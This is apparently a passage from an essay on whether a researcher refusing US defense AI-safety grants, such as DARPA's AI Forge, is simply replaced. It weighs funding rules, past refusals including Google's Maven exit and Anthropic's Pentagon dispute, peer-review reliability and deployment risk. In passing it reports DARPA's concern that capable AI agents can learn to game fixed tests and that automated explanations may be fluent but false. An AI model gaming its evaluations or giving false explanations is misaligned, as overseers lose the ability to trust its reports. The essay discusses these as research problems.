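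A researcher who drops out before sending a full proposal frees no money, because DARPA hadn't set any aside for her. If she has sent an abstract, the program manager will have replied within 30 days to encourage or discourage a full proposal. If an encouraged team then drops out, the program manager gets some warning that few teams will apply, perhaps early enough to amend the call.

If a researcher withdraws soon after selection, DARPA hasn't yet signed anything with her. The claim that "someone else will get it" is most likely to be true at this point, provided an acceptable proposal went unfunded for lack of money.

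If a researcher leaves a project at the end of a stage, DARPA can decline to continue it and use the next stage's money elsewhere. If she leaves in the middle of a stage and her university can't offer anyone to take over, DARPA can recover the money that the project no longer needs. But by then the two years for committing the money may have passed, and DARPA generally can't put it into a new project, apart from narrow exceptions for replacing the original performer. Leaving mid-stage is therefore the refusal most likely to leave money unspent, as well as the most damaging to the project.

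### How this would work in AI Forge

AI Forge is a good test of these rules because it funds the kind of research that many AI safety researchers already do. DARPA and the NSF developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency. They began with a workshop for eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. According to the NSF, the resulting report set out 15 research challenges in AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which the program will revisit every six months.

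In June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities to describe what they could contribute. Each university could send one response, authorized by a senior administrator. The nearly 130 responses DARPA received show that university administrations were interested, but not that particular laboratories had strong projects ready, because a response ran to eight pages at most and committed the university to nothing. They are therefore weaker evidence than DARPA suggested when it presented them as proof of urgent nationwide demand. Even so, a program with that many interested universities is unlikely to run short of applicants.

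The terms for actual projects are stricter:

- **Applications:** each university may submit one abstract per cycle, addressing one challenge.
- **Money:** the first cycle capped each budget at $1.5 million, including labor and overhead. Teams estimate their cloud computing costs separately. DARPA had earlier expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more.
- **Time:** at least 20 percent of the lead researcher's time for 12 months.
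- **People:** only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign nationals can take part if the government approves.
- **Results:** the work must be fundamental research, and teams are expected to release what they produce under a permissive open-source license.
- **Later calls:** the organizers expect to issue a new one about every six months.

The department's October announcement put AI Forge at $40 million but didn't specify how many years that covers or how much of it NSF would pay. That amount would fund 26 projects at the first-cycle cap, or fewer if it also had to cover computing and administration.

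GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first cycle as closed, but in August 2026 GovSignals' public page showed 129 participating institutions and still no active projects. There is therefore no record yet of a winning team withdrawing, and the likely replacements have to be inferred from the rules.

#### Before the abstract

If a researcher declines to apply, the first person to replace her may be a colleague, because her university can submit only one abstract. If she does apply, she may prevent a colleague from applying, so the calculation should include the value of what that colleague would have done. She could still join another university's project as a co-leader, since that doesn't count against her own university's limit.

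If nobody at her university applies, the competition has one fewer abstract. The money then goes to another university, but not necessarily to the same subject. Even if all 129 institutions applied, the 15 challenges would average fewer than nine abstracts each. The governing council considers all of them. A researcher who declines to work on interpretability might therefore free up a place for a team working on adversarial robustness. Whether that matters to her depends on how much more she values one subject than the other.

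The replacement team will at least be led by a university or military academy. National laboratories and government-sponsored research centers can't take part, and companies, including defense contractors, can join only as partners, with approval. However, these rules don't determine how careful the next university team would be.

#### Between the abstract and the contract

If a team withdraws before it pitches, the council could invite another or hear fewer pitches. If a winner withdraws, the obvious replacements are the teams that pitched and lost, because the council has already read their abstracts and questioned them.

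How quickly a replacement can sign a contract also matters. When DARPA surveyed the universities, it asked whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being chosen. Among the losing teams, an agency may prefer one whose university signs contracts quickly over a slightly better one whose university is slow.

The council could also save the money for the next call. Teams that lost in the first cycle may revise their ideas and try again, so a six-month delay might produce a stronger replacement. The replacement might also be a different kind of project, because the list of challenges changes. According to GovSignals, the second cycle's report adds a section on AI assurance, which covers how people can verify difficult results from AI systems and justify continuing to trust them. The next schedule is due on October 23.

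New calls are so frequent that refused money is unlikely to expire. Expiry may be even less likely if DARPA has already obligated the money to Riverside Research, the contractor that runs the competition. If a university refused, the money would stay with Riverside, which could use it for another subcontract without a new federal award.

#### During the project

If a lead researcher leaves partway through a 12-month project, someone on her own team will probably replace her. A project can have any number of co-leaders, who may come from other universities and have no minimum time commitment. A co-leader would already know the plan and could take over much faster than an outside team could start. The change would need approval, and the new leader would have to free up 20 percent of their time for the rest of the project.

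At this point the researcher has largely chosen the next team herself. If she is unsure about staying, she can reduce the risk of a careless successor by recruiting a co-leader she trusts before she sends the abstract.

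## What happened when specialists refused defense work

AI Forge is too new to have a record of teams dropping out, so evidence on whether others replace those who refuse has to come from refusals that journalists and investigators followed at the time. In the 1980s, thousands of scientists pledged to refuse missile defense money. In 2007, the American Anthropological Association opposed an Army program that wanted to hire anthropologists. In 2018, Google decided to let a military AI contract expire, and in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused terms the Pentagon demanded.

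The Google and Anthropic disputes concern company contracts, not research grants. The four cases also can't show how often funders replace specialists who refuse, because people remember these refusals for being large and bitter, and nobody keeps a list of the less public ones. The cases do show how each funder found a replacement and roughly how long it took, but they provide much less evidence of how good the replacements were.

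### Physicists and missile defense

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, and the Pentagon set up an office to run the program, called the Strategic Defense Initiative. In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge. Its signers called the program ill-conceived and dangerous, and promised not to seek or accept its money. Of the four refusals, this one is closest to a researcher declining a grant, although most signers had not yet been offered any money.

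By May 1986 the organizers had counted about 6,500 signers. Roughly 3,700 were professors or other senior researchers, and most of the rest were graduate students. The organizers said more than half the faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments had signed. But James Ionson, who ran the program office's research effort for universities and small companies, said the office had received around 3,000 applications, far more than it could pay for, and that almost every campus wanted to take part.

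These two figures count different things. An application usually represents a team, and some came from companies, where few people had signed. Many signers couldn't have led a funded project because they were students or worked on subjects the office didn't fund. If one in ten of the senior signers would otherwise have applied, the office would have lost 370 applications and still had 3,000 to choose from, so it could have funded as many projects as before.

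The pledge might still have made those projects worse, though the totals don show whether it did. It was strongest in the best physics departments, so the missing applications could have been among the most promising, and some of the 3,000 may have been poor. Ionson also had a reason to advertise demand, because his office was asking Congress for more money.

### Anthropologists and the Human Terrain System

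Starting in 2007, the Army's Human Terrain System attached small teams of civilians and soldiers to combat brigades in Afghanistan and Iraq to explain local society to commanders. The program's founders wanted anthropologists for many of the civilian posts.

On October 31, 2007, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association declared its disapproval of the Human Terrain System, an Army program that placed social scientists with combat units. The board argued that people in a war zone could not freely consent to questions from someone working with armed troops. It also feared that the Army would use their answers to choose targets, and that anthropologists elsewhere would come under suspicion. The statement didn't forbid members to join the program, and a few did.

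The Army was already expanding the program from a handful of teams to one for each of 26 combat brigades, and it filled most of the posts with people from fields other than anthropology. By 2009 the program employed roughly 400 people, about half a dozen of whom had doctorates in anthropology. Its other social scientists had studied subjects such as political science, history and international relations, and many knew neither the region nor its languages.

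In 2010 the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research organization, delivered an independent assessment that Congress had ordered. The assessors found serious faults in how the program recruited, trained and managed its staff, but most of the commanders they interviewed thought the teams were useful. A 2013 National Defense University study similarly found that commanders were generally positive, that the teams varied enormously, and that the program had grown faster than it could find suitable people. One brigade commander estimated in 2007 that his unit's combat operations had fallen by 60 percent after his team arrived, but his estimate doesn't separate the effect of the team's work from everything else that changed in his area.

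The Army would have struggled to recruit qualified anthropologists even without the association's opposition. Few American anthropologists had done fieldwork in Iraq or Afghanistan. The work was dangerous, and three of the program's social scientists died after attacks. In 2009 the Army turned its contractors into government employees at much lower pay, and many left. The evaluators found that the replacements were often poorly qualified, but they had no teams of willing, qualified anthropologists to compare them with, so their findings don't show how much better the program would have been if the association had stayed silent.

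The replacements also came from professions with different rules. An anthropologist who joined had to answer to colleagues who cared a great deal about consent, while a political scientist or a former intelligence analyst might not. The Army could therefore fill a post with someone who wasn't under that pressure. It closed the program in 2014 after spending more than $700 million on it. The Pentagon continued to fund social science at universities through a separate grant program, the Minerva Initiative.

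### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to use machine learning to find objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied software and engineers under a subcontract. When the work became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract, which ended in March 2019.

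Google gave the Pentagon about nine months to find a replacement, and other companies were already working on Project Maven. In March 2019, The Intercept reported that Anduril, a new defense company, had won Maven work. That December, Business Insider reported that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, had taken over Google's role. The Pentagon can divide such work among several contractors, so neither report shows that one company took over exactly what Google gave up.

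No public document shows that Google's departure stopped or delayed Maven. This is weak evidence that it didn't, because the Pentagon didn't publish a timetable for the project or accuracy figures that would let outsiders compare Google's models with later ones. Google also gave months of notice, and Maven had several suppliers, which would hide most disruption.

The Pentagon had other firms to turn to. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI companies and found that they generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. He concluded that its contract law and procurement rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Bowne was a military lawyer working with the Air Force's AI accelerator at MIT, so companies hostile to defense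 work may have been less likely to respond. Still, if more firms are deterred by slow contracts than by moral objections, the Pentagon can partly make up for refusals by offering better terms, as in the earlier example of a fixed budget.

Google's refusal didn't last. In June 2018 the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that commitment in February 2025. A year later, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, Google was among the companies the Pentagon turned to. By then Maven had also grown much larger. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, describes it as the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence. Palantir runs it, and analysts have passed its data to Claude and other language models to identify possible targets. Google's departure didn't prevent this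 growth, though nobody can say whether Google would have resisted it if it had stayed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's contract contained two limits. Wiblin (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast host who supports the company in the dispute, describes them as bans on mass domestic surveillance and on decisions to kill made by AI alone. The Pentagon wanted to remove these limits. It insisted that defense software be available for "all lawful purposes", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

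Anthropic was willing to keep selling Claude with the limits in place, but it lost the government as a customer because it refused a contract term. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and phase it out within six months. The government also banned defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. A researcher who declines a grant has no reason to expect anything like this.

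#### Who signed instead, and on what terms

The Pentagon found another supplier almost immediately. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported the same day, citing an unnamed source, that the Pentagon had already moved on to OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had won approval for classified work that week. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to let the military use their tools in any lawful way.

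OpenAI nevertheless says that its contracts contain limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a statement of July 8 in which the company listed three uses that its contracts exclude:

- mass domestic surveillance
- directing autonomous weapons systems
- high-stakes automated decisions

If this description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like the ones it had rejected from Anthropic, plus one more. Wiblin also claimed in March that the government had given OpenAI the same contract-termination conditions it had called intolerable a month earlier. But a company's summary of its contract can leave out the most important clauses, including those on who decides whether an operation breaks the rules.

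That question may explain the difference. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in February that federal law and Pentagon policy already prohibited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. So the department could sign a clause that restated its own reading of the law while refusing to let a supplier apply a stricter one. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, defended the Pentagon on these grounds. According to Wiblin, Luckey argued that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to judge who is a civilian, and that elected leaders should make that judgment.

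The definition of surveillance could matter just as much. According to Axios' source, the last deal Michael offered Anthropic would have required it to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Anthropic might call this mass surveillance even if a government lawyer considered it lawful. Whether OpenAI's ban covers bought data depends on the wording of its contract, so the published limits alone don't show that OpenAI is as strict as Anthropic.

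#### How long the replacement took

Removing Claude took far longer than finding another supplier. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that just starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The military was using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran at the time. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and the Maven work had moved "months ago".

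Several people familiar with the matter, however, told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They specifically described its use through Maven. On October 5, after the BBC asked about this, an official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The statement came a little over seven months after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks after his original deadline.

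Michael may have been counting only some versions of Maven, or the BBC's sources may have been describing the last few systems to change. Michael was defending his own decision, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous. But the official's statement fits a slow removal better than a quick one. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play".

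The seven months reflect more than technical difficulty. In March a California court had issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favor (reproduced in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*), and officials may have hesitated while judges considered the ban. The country was also at war, which made it risky to replace tools that analysts relied on. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models throughout, so the dispute didn't leave it without a working system.

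#### Whether the replacement was as good

Most public judgments of quality come from people with a reason to defend the change. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Stan (2026) reported in October, in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon, so it would be unlikely to announce that Maven had become worse.

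Michael's comparison is also weak because AI companies release better models every few months, so people who try a new ChatGPT after an older Claude will often prefer the newer model. A fair test would compare the replacement with the Claude model the Pentagon could have had in the same month, since the replacement could be better than the older Claude but worse than the current one.

One anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on features missing from the government's GenAI.mil platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their inbox. Claude might have been just as frustrating on that platform, so the comparison is weak evidence that the replacements were inferior.

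The department changed how it buys AI. Michael called its earlier dependence on a single model a mistake and said it now wanted several. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) names xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can download and run themselves. Once the military has its own copy of such a model, the developer can't easily withdraw it. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have made the next company's refusal less disruptive to the Pentagon.

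#### The lawsuits

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. It won one case and lost the other, largely because the laws define a supply chain risk differently.

The California case concerned a military procurement law aimed at the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. In its August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the supply chain risk designation was invalid under the law and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. The court permanently blocked it.

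The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, even without hostile intent. On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents. The model had declined to help researchers at one agency with some questions, and Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

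Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court acted in the last days of November, the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts at the start of December.

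Anthropic wouldn't necessarily get the work back if it won in court. The courts are deciding whether the government may ban the company, and the Pentagon could still choose other suppliers even without a ban.

#### Possible legislation

Congress could settle part of the dispute by writing limits on military AI into law. In July, a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put strong limits in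 the final text.

Lawmakers were still arguing about the bill's contents on December 1, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add chip export controls. Anything left out of the bill will be left to the new Congress in January, which will have Democratic majorities in both chambers.

If Congress banned a use outright, a contract for "all lawful purposes" would exclude that use no matter which company held the contract. A supplier's refusal would then make less difference to that use, though companies could still differ in how readily they noticed or reported violations.

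### How the replacements compare

How quickly refusers were replaced depended on what they were already doing. The missile-defense office had many applications and wasn't yet using the refusers' work, so it could fund other people. Google gave months of notice on a project with several contractors. Anthropic's models were in daily use, and removing them took most of a year even though other companies were eager to step in. The Army needed a couple of years to build up its teams, and did so by accepting people with different training.

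If a researcher with a grant offer leaves after other teams have built on her methods or software, the agency may find a successor quickly and still need months to recover. The budget rules don't capture this delay, so her estimate of N should allow for any time the next team loses in catching up.

There is less evidence on quality. Independent evaluators studied only the Human Terrain System, where they found poorly qualified recruits whose work most commanders still valued. This case is also the closest to the mass refusal that AICRAFT's defender warned about, because the Army was looking for a rare kind of expert and much of the profession opposed the program. It gives some support to the idea that quality falls when a whole field stays away, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a single refusal.

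The other three cases contain no evidence that the replacement did worse work, but nobody independently measured its quality. The claim that "someone else will do it" therefore has much better support than the claim that the replacement will do it badly.

All four programs were also priorities for top government officials, and three of them served wars the United States was fighting or supporting at the time. Officials had unusual reasons to find replacements, and they had the money to pay for them. A boycott can end differently when the institution it targets has less at stake. Researchers dropped their 2018 boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, after it promised not to develop autonomous weapons. A modest program in AI interpretability probably has fewer powerful defenders than Maven did. If its best applicants stayed away, officials might replace them more slowly than the four programs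 suggest, or spend the money on something else.

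## Whether the replacement would be less careful

Past refusals are weak evidence of whether the next team would be less careful. A researcher with an offer can instead look at how her likely replacements work and how similar their proposals are to hers. She also has to check whether more careful safety research leads to less harm, which people on both sides tend to assume without checking.

### How to tell whether a team is careful

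An outsider could check for four habits in a team's past work:

- It publishes the tests that failed as well as those that worked.
- It lets people with no stake in the result run the tests again.
- It says where its method stops working.
- It refuses to vouch for a system in conditions it hasn't tested.

A stricter standard comes from the engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that military AI should meet it too. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Under this standard, a safety claim covers one use, sets a maximum failure rate for it, and rests on evidence that independent reviewers can examine. One common scale has four levels. The lowest allows a protective function to fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and the highest no more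 than 0.01 percent.

Numbers like these can show when a team is claiming too much. To say with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less often than some rate f, a team needs about 3/f consecutive tests without a failure, which is roughly 300 tests for a rate of 1 percent and 30,000 for 0.01 percent. A team that declared its system fit for the top level after 300 clean tests would be careless, however clever its science. Even 30,000 clean tests would show little if the test conditions didn't resemble those in which soldiers would use the system.

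Some of a team's care also comes from the program's requirements. DARPA's CLARA call requires logical proofs behind a system's outputs, as Daigle reported, and this would apply to the original team and its replacement alike. AI Forge teams must demonstrate their results to the program's governing council, according to GovSignals. Such terms limit how careless a replacement can be, but neither program advertises a duty to publish failed tests. The best evidence on whether a replacement would publish them is probably the published papers of the groups most likely to apply.

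### How close the runner-up comes

DARPA doesn't publish its reviewers' scores, so the evidence on how well reviewers separate winners from runners-up comes from other funders. Much of it concerns the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated the NIH's review process and compared how different reviewers evaluated the same application. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports the researchers' finding that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

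Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, found that discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, individual reviewers scored 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. An applicant who narrowly lost in one panel might therefore have won in another.

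*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat better picture, based on a larger set of 134,991 real reviews from four Norwegian funders. Differences between applications explained only 18 to 29 percent of the variation in single reviews. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised the figure to between 50 and 65 percent. Reaching 75 percent, a common threshold for good reliability, would have required 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15 percent more than the others, perhaps because they noticed more points open to dispute.

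These figures allow a rough estimate of how far a runner-up falls short. Suppose the winner's average score is 0.4 standard deviations above the runner-up's (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). If differences between proposals explain half the variation in scores, and the scores follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the real gap is only 0.2 standard deviations. There is then about a 39 percent chance that a very large panel would have preferred the runner-up. If those differences explain 65 percent of the variation, the chance is still about 35 percent. DARPA may be less able than the Norwegian funders to tell which proposal is better, since it sometimes lets a program manager review small awards alone.

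Reviewers agree more than this in some programs. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European fellowship program, found very high agreement, usually among three experts. It suggests that the quality of the proposals might partly explain this. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high mark will agree with each other, but their marks won't do much to separate the winner from the runner-up.

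#### Whether better scores lead to better research

Reviewers could disagree often and still be right on average. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with what the grants produced. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer follow-up patents.

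Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, replied by re-analyzing the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20 percent, the range that matters for refusals because the funding cut-off usually falls inside it. Within this group, the more productive of two grants had the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Most of the scores' predictive power came from the top 2 percent. *Research Funding*, which argues for awarding some grants by lottery, cites two earlier studies with similar results, one of more than 400 renewal applications and one of 1,492 applications.

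Li and Agha's result and the reply to it are compatible, since scores can separate strong proposals from weak ones across the whole range and still be nearly useless near the cut-off. But all these studies share a flaw, which two NIH officials described in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015). Researchers can only count the papers from funded grants. The few projects funded despite worse scores weren't typical of those with such scores, and the NIH had negotiated changes to projects after the reviews. Reviewers may therefore judge proposals better than a weak link between scores and results suggests.

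That skill probably lies mostly in spotting bad proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time on whether a poorer application deserved money, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time for the top-scoring ones. So the runner-up in a crowded competition is probably about as promising as the winner. A researcher in the top 2 percent may be much harder to replace, as may anyone whose only rivals submitted proposals that reviewers judged unacceptable.

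#### Why a good score doesn't mean a careful team

This evidence all concerns scientific promise, which reviewers try to predict and citations measure imperfectly. A brilliant team can still leave its failed tests out of its papers. If review scores are unrelated to care, the replacement will, on average, be as careful as the average acceptable applicant. The expected loss of care when a researcher refuses is then the difference between her own care and that average, even if her proposal scored only slightly higher than the runner-up's.

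This supports accepting the grant only if the researcher really is more careful than most applicants, and many people would rate themselves that way. The argument also assumes that reviewers ignore care, but reviewers in a program about AI assurance may well reward a good testing plan.

### Who wins the awards

Recent winners of defense awards for trustworthy AI include many ordinary university researchers. In October, Ventsias (2026) reported a five-year, $7.5 million defense award to a team led by Rutgers, with members from Maryland, MIT, Drexel and the University of Illinois Chicago. The team will try to combine machine learning with logical rules so that systems draw more dependable conclusions. One of the Maryland researchers, Soheil Feizi, also shares a DARPA award to build tests of language models' robustness. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M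 DARPA Award* lists Andrew Wilson of New York University among his partners.

The losing teams are often similar to the winners. In 2023, for example, the Defense Department and the NSF chose a team led by Columbia University from 15 proposals for a $20 million AI institute, according to HS Today's *DoD Co-funds Institute to Research the Neural, Biological, and Cognitive Foundations*. The agencies could have looked for a replacement among the other 14 teams. GovSignals' list of universities participating in AI Forge includes MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as many smaller institutions. Someone who turned down an AI Forge grant for reasons of conscience could easily be replaced by a colleague she respects.

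The Rutgers team plans to release open-source software and try it on problems such as autonomous systems and emergency response. Outsiders will be able to repeat those tests, which is a good sign. The team's announcement doesn't mention independent testing or acceptable failure rates, but university press releases seldom do, so the omission is only weak evidence of carelessness.

Some defense research contracts go to organizations other than universities. In October 2026, DARPA gave a contract for AI assurance work to Concurrent Technologies Corporation, a nonprofit that does engineering work mainly for government agencies. An organization like that has less reason to publish its failures than academics, who need papers for their careers. But it may know more about the military's formal testing standards, so it could be more careful by Khlaaf and Myers West's criteria. A researcher should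 check a defense contractor's record before assuming that its work would be sloppier than hers.

### One refusal and a general refusal

How much care a program loses depends on how many applicants share the researcher's habits, and on how many of those applicants refuse.

Suppose 100 acceptable teams apply for 20 awards, and 30 of the 100 publish their failed tests. If scores are unrelated to this habit, about six of the winners will have it, as will about 24 of the 80 teams that lost. If one of those six winners refuses, there is a 30 percent chance that its replacement will also publish its failed tests. If 90 of the 100 teams had the habit, the chance would be 90 percent, and the refusal would barely matter.

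Widespread refusal changes who applies. Suppose 25 of the 30 teams that publish their failures stay away. The agency then chooses from 75 teams, only five of which are this careful, and it should expect one or two careful winners instead of six. If another careful team refuses, its replacement has less than a 7 percent chance of being careful too. The agency may also recruit people from other fields, as the Army did when anthropologists opposed the Human Terrain System.

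This example partly supports AICRAFT's defender, because it shows that each refusal does more harm as others join in. But it assumes that the people who refuse are the careful ones. Objecting to war is different from reporting failed experiments, and no study seems to have compared the two. If refusers are no more careful than anyone else, even a large boycott would barely change the proportion of careful teams, at least until the agency ran short of acceptable proposals.

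### Whether careful work reduces harm

People who defend taking defense money generally treat better safety work as better for the world. DARPA is funding AI Forge partly because it "hypothesizes" that safety work can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The NSF describes the same idea on its page as the principle on which the two agencies designed the program. Neither agency has results to support it yet.

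In the program's first list of research challenges, DARPA says it wants records that show what went into an AI system, which parts other AI systems wrote, and what changed in the latest version. Officers could then see how an update changed the risks before approving it. DARPA expects such records to let the military field AI widely, "with both speed and confidence".

Faster deployment could cancel out the gain in safety. A commander will use a system once the risk seems acceptable to him, but some of that risk falls on civilians. Safety research may reduce the risk just enough for him to accept it while the system is still too dangerous for everyone else. If the research prevents small failures, there may also be less warning before a large one.

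Khlaaf and Myers West argue that safety language can have this effect even if the systems don't improve. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they borrow engineering terms and use them more loosely. Engineers use "safety case" for a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific setting. AI companies have applied the term to claims about a model in general, such as that it won't cause a catastrophe, without saying how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the claim to fail. An official who recognizes the term may think a system has met the engineering standard and approve it.

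The strongest part of their paper is this account of how the terms changed. They don't show that any military fielded a system because of safety research, and one of their main examples suggests the opposite. Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic in Gaza despite evidence that such models were inaccurate in Arabic, evidently without waiting for assurance that the models were safe.

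That example supports the usual reply to Khlaaf and Myers West, that militaries will field AI anyway, so it had better be reliable. The US military also used Claude in its operations against Iran in 2026, long before AI Forge had funded any research. For systems already in use, more reliable methods should save lives. But some officials hold back from using AI because of its flaws. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases" because of their security flaws. Research that fixed those flaws might remove her objection and lead the Navy to use models it would otherwise have avoided.

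AI Forge's research questions also overlap with what Khlaaf and Myers West want. DARPA concedes that today's fixed tests don't credibly predict how AI agents will perform, and that capable agents can learn to game them. It also warns that automated explanations of a model's behavior may be fluent but false, and lead people to trust the model too much. A careless team would be more likely to produce such explanations. The program's second list of challenges, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, includes how to justify continued trust in a system "for a particular mission as conditions change", which is close to what engineers call a safety case. The remaining disagreement is about who decides how much risk is acceptable, which no interpretability method can settle. Khlaaf and Myers West want the public and its elected representatives to decide.

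#### How faster deployment changes the calculation

The value of the researcher's work on the grant (G) and the value of the next team's work (N) can each be positive or negative, depending on what commanders do with the results.

Suppose a military uses a system 1,000 times a year and it fails dangerously 5 percent of the time, or 50 times. The researcher would cut the failure rate to 2 percent, and the next team to 4 percent. The table measures G and N by the failures each team would prevent in a year, so a negative number means extra failures.

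| What commanders do | Uses after her work | Uses after the next team's work | G | N | G − N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the system as often as before | 1,000 | 1,000 | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| Use it more only if she does the work | 4,000 | 1,000 | −30 | +10 | −40 |
| Use it more whichever team does the work | 4,000 | 4,000 | −30 | −110 | +80 |

If the next team is certain to get the money and both teams have equally valuable alternatives, D is G − N. If commanders would use the system equally often whichever team did the work, her greater care is a reason to accept. If only her evidence would persuade commanders to use the system more, her skill becomes a reason to refuse, because the next team's weaker work would have left them suspicious. Her work still prevents failures on balance as long as commanders use the system fewer than 2,500 times a year.

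If commanders would trust either team, both projects do harm, but hers does much less. She is then like George, the chemist whose replacement would have been keener, and her case for accepting depends on the money going to the next team if she refuses. If the money would instead go unspent, her refusal would prevent 30 failures a year.

The table includes only failures. With 4,000 uses and a 2 percent failure rate, the system does what its users want 3,920 times a year. AE Studio would presumably count most of those uses as benefits, while the reader who objected to AICRAFT would count many of them as harms.

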